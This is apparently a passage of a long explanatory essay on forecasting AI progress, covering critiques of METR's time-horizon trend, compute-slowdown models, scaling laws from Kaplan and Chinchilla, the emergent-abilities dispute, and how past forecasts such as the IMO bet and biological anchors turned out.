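The flat stretch is a bigger problem for forecasts than for past data. Nobody knows how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's earlier set. If month-long tasks are little harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement in models would lengthen horizons sharply. If they are far harder, horizons could stop growing even while models kept improving at the same rate.

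Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs add less information than METR's formula implies. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Measuring horizons more precisely therefore requires more tasks, and rerunning the same ones would help much less.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the length of each task as exactly known, though it may rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times on a task would raise or lower them by a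 factor of 2.3.

The doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' time horizons. If every task really took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Some known errors make the measured horizons too short, and others make them too long. METR averages only people's successful attempts, but those who failed would probably have needed longer, and taking them into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But some tasks rank among the longest only because somebody overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

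An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks would take an average professional one hour, but its 16-hour tasks would take 32. A horizon that seemed to double four times, from 1 hour to 16, would really have doubled five times, from 1 hour to 32. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be about 2.9 months, so growth would be faster than published.

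### From checkable tasks to ordinary work

A program can score most of METR's tasks. Developers prefer such tasks for reinforcement learning, so METR's tests may favour the skills that are easiest to train. The November update reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The update also included work that needs judgement.

In one such test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. METR still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

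These ratings show improvement but not a rate that could be extrapolated. A move from below the bar to just above it could be a large or small step, and the ratings have no unit for comparing it with next year's. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do the tasks that employees actually give them. Naam compares these results with time horizons he estimated from the same models' capability-index scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His figures imply that the models could reliably do internal tasks only up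 to about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the horizons for those models were converted by Naam from index scores rather than measured directly by METR. The conversion is least reliable for the strongest models, where METR has few suitable tasks. But even if the conversion made the horizons three times too long, the gap with OpenAI's internal work would still be elevenfold.

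Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the index might not be the best measure to convert from. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, could be far ahead of the other two companies. The third, which has the clearest numerical consequences, is that some of the tasks employees give the model may be impossible, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file or the request is based on a mistake.

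Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the impossible tasks reduce its 80% horizon to a fifth, but its 50% horizon by only a third. They could therefore account for a good part of a 33-fold gap at 80% success, though hardly all of it. Why the model fails matters little to a manager deciding what to delegate, but it matters to a forecaster, because better models will still fail tasks that are impossible, for example because a file is missing.

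A constant gap would push back the forecast dates without changing the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. METR found a similar pattern in July 2025, when time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates. Self-driving was an exception, with horizons doubling only about 0.6 times a year.

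Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap undermines the extrapolation more than a constant one would, because it means that the horizon on real work takes longer to double. But four months of data from one company are weak evidence. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

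METR's trend is good evidence about self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. Using it to forecast when AI will do a whole research job requires adding a delay of unknown length, which may be growing.

### A boost that can happen only once

Much of the speed-up since 2024 coincided with a huge expansion of reinforcement learning, which had previously used a tiny share of training compute. Suppose that share rises from 1% to 50% in two years, while total training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. Once it accounts for half the total, its share cannot double again, so it can grow little faster than total compute does.

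*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, argued on these grounds that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

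The gains from reinforcement learning have also been steadier than some people expected. Before GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning could bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the more recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, and some to AI systems doing more of the research. Only the first is clearly temporary, so nobody can tell how much progress would slow when the expansion ends without knowing how much each contributed.

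### What happens if compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, asks what would happen to the trend if developers could no longer expand their computing power so quickly. In a simplified form, their model says that the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

H = k(AC)^γ

The constant γ is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of AC. If compute grows at rate g and efficiency at rate G, the horizon grows at rate γ(G + g).

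Efficiency comes from research, and the only research input in the model is compute for experiments. If this grows as fast as training compute, the research production equation implies that G eventually settles at rg, where r is the returns to research. The horizon then grows at the rate

γ(1 + r)g

Since γ and r are constants, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth halves, the doubling time of the horizon eventually doubles. A slowdown in compute slows progress both by shrinking the next training run and by leaving researchers with fewer experiments from which to find better algorithms.

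The table applies this rule to two starting points, the seven-month trend and the current 3.6-month trend. Both are assumed to have come from fivefold yearly growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Long-run doubling time, starting from 7 months | Long-run doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 5.3 months |
| 2-fold | 16 months | 8.4 months |
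| 1.5-fold | 28 months | 14 months |

Slower compute growth takes time to have its full effect. Suppose r is 1, so that compute and algorithms contribute equally, and compute growth drops suddenly from fivefold to twofold a year. The 3.6-month doubling time immediately lengthens to about 5 months because training runs grow more slowly. It then gradually lengthens towards 8.4 months as algorithmic progress slows too.

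Small differences in the doubling time matter more for distant milestones. Going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work requires 2.6 doublings, and reaching tasks that take a year requires 6.2. AI would reach these milestones in about 9 and 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, but in about 22 months and more than four years if each takes 8.4 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own compute to forecast when AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% success. Their model's date was seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implied. They fitted the model to data from 2019 to 2025, so this forecast starts from the slower trend.

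The weakest part of the argument is the fixed proportion between horizons and compute. Horizons, compute, spending and staff all grew exponentially over the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the history whether compute caused all of the growth in horizons. The proportion also seems to have changed already. If compute grows fivefold a year, the seven-month trend implies about 0.7 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of compute, and the current trend implies about 1.4. If the change came from the expansion of reinforcement learning, the proportion may return to the lower figure. If it came from AI systems doing research, the model omits the cause, because extra researchers in the model achieve nothing without extra compute.

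I would still expect slower compute growth to bend the line to some degree... 

### When the tests run out

The trend could also become impossible to measure before it ends.

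## Predicting particular abilities from training compute

Time horizons and capability indexes track general progress by date, but a developer planning a large training run wants to know what that particular run will produce with a given amount of compute. Researchers can partly predict this by training many small models and extrapolating from them.

### A law for model size and data

The simplest scaling law relates loss to compute alone, but a developer also has to divide the compute between a bigger model and more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a law that covers both:

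L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the error that no amount of compute can remove. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar amounts of compute.

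| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's removable error came from too little data. The law implies that, to split compute C best between model size and data, model size should grow in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal, so a is close to 0.5. Model size and data should then grow at the same rate, which is where the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from.

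Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent *a* in three ways. Following models of fixed size through training gave 0.50, comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the whole formula at once gave 0.46. The largest of the nine budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Gopher's was about 190 times that. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla to test this prediction. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

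### How small runs misled the first forecasters

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had extrapolated from small runs and concluded, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of data only to C^0.27. With 10,000 times the compute, a developer following their law would make the model about 830 times as big and use 12 times as much text, while under the later law both would grow 100-fold. Their law influenced the design of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The 3.7-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from correcting this mistake.

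*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman et al., 2024) found the causes by reproducing the old result and then changing the method step by step. It used over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Method | Estimated exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
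| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, without the decay | 0.50 |

During the warm-up, developers start with small weight adjustments and gradually enlarge them. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the 20-token rule, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so it should have finished training long before its warm-up ended. Small models therefore seemed to need much more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with compute than it did.

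An error that affected all sizes equally would have moved the line up or down without changing its slope. These errors were worst for the smallest models, so they tilted it, and the mistake grew with every extra power of ten. The quality of the fit gave no warning. In the reproduction, the wrong line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, and the right one explained 99.7%. (Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and a partial correction brought it down to 0.73.)

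Chinchilla's own analysis contained a smaller mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from one of its graphs and found that the program fitting the whole formula had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while Chinchilla's other two methods gave about 20. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

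Small runs can still help predict the performance of larger models, but they take more care than most researchers have given them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. For their smallest model, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Careless tuning distorts the results most for the smallest models, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning,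 extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a single large model's performance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a law of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

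OpenAI also made predictions about an ability, writing short Python programs, which it measured with a benchmark called HumanEval. It found that

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so a small model's slow progress on a hard problem is visible. But the model has to solve the problem occasionally, and measuring a pass rate of 0.1% takes thousands of attempts.

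OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate or nearly accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This was an impressive result for problems that small models could sometimes solve, but it did not test whether anyone could predict success on problems they never solved, which is where a new ability would appear.

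In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse at this, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a further decline. Instead, GPT-4 did far better.

### Why predictable error does not give predictable abilities

Many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. With 90% success per step, it completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). With 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

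Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step:

| Relative compute | Success per step | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 73% |

On a benchmark of 200 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about one right. A researcher who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that more compute hardly helps, but could have forecast the whole right-hand column by measuring success per step.

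A small error in the estimated success rate per step can make that forecast badly wrong, though. If the true rate is 99% but the forecaster expects 98%, the forecast for 50 steps is 36% instead of 60%. For 500 steps, it is too low by a factor of more than 100. Real tasks also violate the forecast's assumptions, because some steps are much harder than others and a model that notices its own mistakes can recover from them. Usually nobody knows how many steps a task has.

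### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly do arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the threshold was about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

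One of their cases shows that a flat trend can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying alternatives. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates the jumps. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores jumped when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but rose smoothly when the same answers earned partial credit for how close they were. Testing on many more problems showed that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict rule, and that accuracy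 fell with answer length roughly as p^n implies.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probability the model gave each option. They also created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

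Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. The four available GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so a gradual rise between them would have looked like a sudden jump.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found on six BIG-Bench tasks that loss improved in small models even while scores stayed flat, but they objected that this did not help predict where scores would start to rise. Strict scoring is also often the right choice. A program that is 95% correct may not run, so a user who needs it to run will see a sudden improvement even if the loss fell smoothly. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the new measures had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

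There are real thresholds as well. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Someone who understands the task can calculate that minimum in advance, so a sudden change can be predictable, but nobody understands most real abilities that well.

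### How often a benchmark follows a simple law

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual way to forecast a benchmark score. Researchers first predict loss from training compute, then predict the score from loss. The second step causes most of the problems.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the problem to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the right answer four times the probability but picks the wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change too.

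On a science benchmark called ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. After the researchers adjusted for the probabilities of the wrong options, the correlation was strong for only about 40% of questions, and for accuracy the share was even lower. The Brier score was also hard to predict from compute, even though three of the same researchers had previously used it to smooth away jumps in LaMDA's performance.

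*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often the second step works. Of 46 tasks reexamined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

Small changes in method could turn one pattern into another. In one study, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as models improved, while in another they followed a simple law. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On a different task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Some of this irregularity may come from poor measurement, which Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might fix. The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and fairly small models, so it is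 not a general success rate for forecasts.

Averages over many benchmarks and the capability index are easier to predict than scores on single benchmarks because the irregularities partly cancel out. But a forecaster who wants to know about one dangerous or valuable ability cannot substitute an average for a prediction of that ability.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of openly available models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that scores contain regularities that simple formulas miss. But the network can only recognise patterns that appeared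 in the models it was trained on.

Loss is more reliable for comparing models than for forecasting what they can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their designs differ. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between designs without knowing which abilities the better one will have.

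### Laws for reinforcement learning

Developers now get much of a model's performance from reinforcement learning, where scaling laws are newer and less tested. Loss can keep falling slowly for a very long time, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fitted S-shaped curves, which can take the form

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

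R is the success rate, R₀ is its value before reinforcement learning, and M is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and b sets the curve's steepness. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). In its longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its success rate closely followed the extrapolated curve.

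As with any S-shaped curve, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Take two curves that start at zero with b = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it at 1,550. After 100 GPU-hours, both give a success rate of about 5.5%. After 10,000, they give 55% and 78%. A forecaster needs data from the part of the curve where gains are already slowing, which means spending much of the budget first.

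*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extrapolated across model sizes instead. It fitted a law for mathematical reasoning to models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and applied it to one with 72 billion. It also predicted the rest of a training run from its first steps. Both predictions worked, but the 72-billion-parameter model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest model used to fit the law, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning also follow power laws in compute, and noted that few such laws exist.

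### How far the laws reach, and what a new method does to them

If compute grows fivefold a year, OpenAI's extrapolation of loss over a 10,000-fold increase in compute covers almost six years of growth, and its 1,000-fold extrapolation of programming success covers a little over four. Nobody has shown that abilities small models lack entirely can be predicted over a comparable range. Developers have also never kept their methods unchanged for six years, which limits even forecasts of loss.

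If a new method cuts the compute needed to reach any given loss by a factor of three, developers reach each loss about eight months earlier than the old scaling law predicted, and the forecast's error stays at that size. If the method changes the scaling law's exponent, as the switch from LSTMs to transformers seems to have done, the error keeps growing.

Small runs can also make a method look less useful than it is, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Wei and colleagues describe an early experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less worse at new tasks, but improved models trained with about 10^23, only 14 times as much. Asking models to write out their reasoning began to help with maths problems only at around 10^23 FLOP. These thresholds were not fixed, since other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in smaller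 models of a different type.

Pretraining compute also explains less of a model's final performance than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining and from giving models more compute while they answer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions. It therefore estimates the score attainable with a given budget rather than the score a typical model will get.

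A developer who adopts a new method can train a few small models with it and refit the scaling law. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't know what changed. OpenAI published its predictions for GPT-4 but not the model's size, training compute or training method.

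## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People who cannot train a developer's small models must forecast from published scores, spending figures and their own judgement. Since 2021, several groups have written down such forecasts with dates and probabilities, and many of those dates have passed.

### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's group, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the result was 50.3%. On the exam-style test MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. Models improved somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark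 and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model released on the last day that counted. One day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high instead of far too low. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to a jump of that size, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit and gave only about a 25% chance that the score would pass 50.3% even by 2026.

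Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023, and did much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that most of the sources of improvement he had listed, such as larger models and better prompts, had materialised, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give about 74%. As he admits, two questions are a very small sample.

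The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that were later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
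|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results were linked. If the results were independent, someone who held all four of their probabilities should have given about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would come true. If the results always came true together, the chance could have been as high as 1 in 43 (2.3%). The superforecasters were too pessimistic either way, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test of the forecasts than to four.

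By the end of 2024, forecasters had more data and were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, who predicted how far AI would progress over the next year.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
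| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the accuracy came from timing. OpenAI announced the o3 model around the time of the survey, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had much less left to predict.

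### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had disagreed for years about how suddenly AI would improve. In November 2021, they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a way to test their views. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their estimates of the chance that an AI could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's estimate was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%.

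Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and agreed on the amounts in advance. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so a win would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI won, the evidence would favour Christiano by a ratio of only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, but Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one.

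Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had warned that gold would depend partly on luck, because some years' problems suit machines and AI would have four tries. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck did matter, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The medal therefore provided little evidence about new abilities. Christiano also thought observers could reasonably change their minds very little, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. Both had considered gold unlikely, and the bet mainly shows that Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

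### Forecasts of effects outside the tests

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI overestimated its progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software reads some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton based his advice on a forecast about reading images, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility.

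Also in 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the forecast was wrong mainly about the date. A car that handles nearly every situation can impress in a demonstration years before it is safe without a driver.

Revenue was nearly double the median forecast in the 2025 survey, which is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the revenue rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

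Revenue, public concern and employment also differ too much for one rule to cover all three. A company can start paying for a coding tool within a week, but a hospital needs approval, insurance and new routines before it can replace a doctor. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on practical effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Biological anchors

A different approach is to forecast AI from its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Summaries such as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explain the method, which has five main steps:

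1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. A common estimate is about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Use biology to estimate the training compute that AI would need. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, which gives a low anchor. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed about 10^41, which gives a high one. Other anchors imagine a neural network that does as much computation as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need.
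3. Give each anchor a weight. Cotra gave them 90% in total, and left 10% for the chance that they were all too low.
4. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
5. Predict how much compute the biggest spender could buy each year, from trends in chip prices and budgets, and calculate the chance that it would be enough.

The result was a median date of around 2050. If all the growth rates are constant, the calculation for a single anchor is

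years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

Training GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, took about 10^23 FLOP. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that developers triple their compute every year. Reaching transformative AI would then take about 20 years if algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, but less than 13 if they become three times as efficient each year.

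According to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimates of spending and of compute per dollar were close to what happened, but algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and progress on that fairly easy task was much slower than on the hardest ones. Alexander thinks Cotra's final date for transformative AI was about twenty years too late. That judgment is provisional because it compares Cotra's date with current forecasts, and transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not yet arrived.

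Correcting one number in hindsight also makes the method look better than it was. In 2020, a higher rate of algorithmic progress would have produced a date that many people found absurd, and a forecaster might then have changed another uncertain number to get a more reasonable date.

Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation in different ways, so the amount one of them needs is a poor guide to what another will need. Evolution, for instance, found human intelligence by blind trial and error, and engineers who understood what they were building might need vastly less compute. Similarly, nobody could have worked out the date of the first aeroplane from how much birds eat. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

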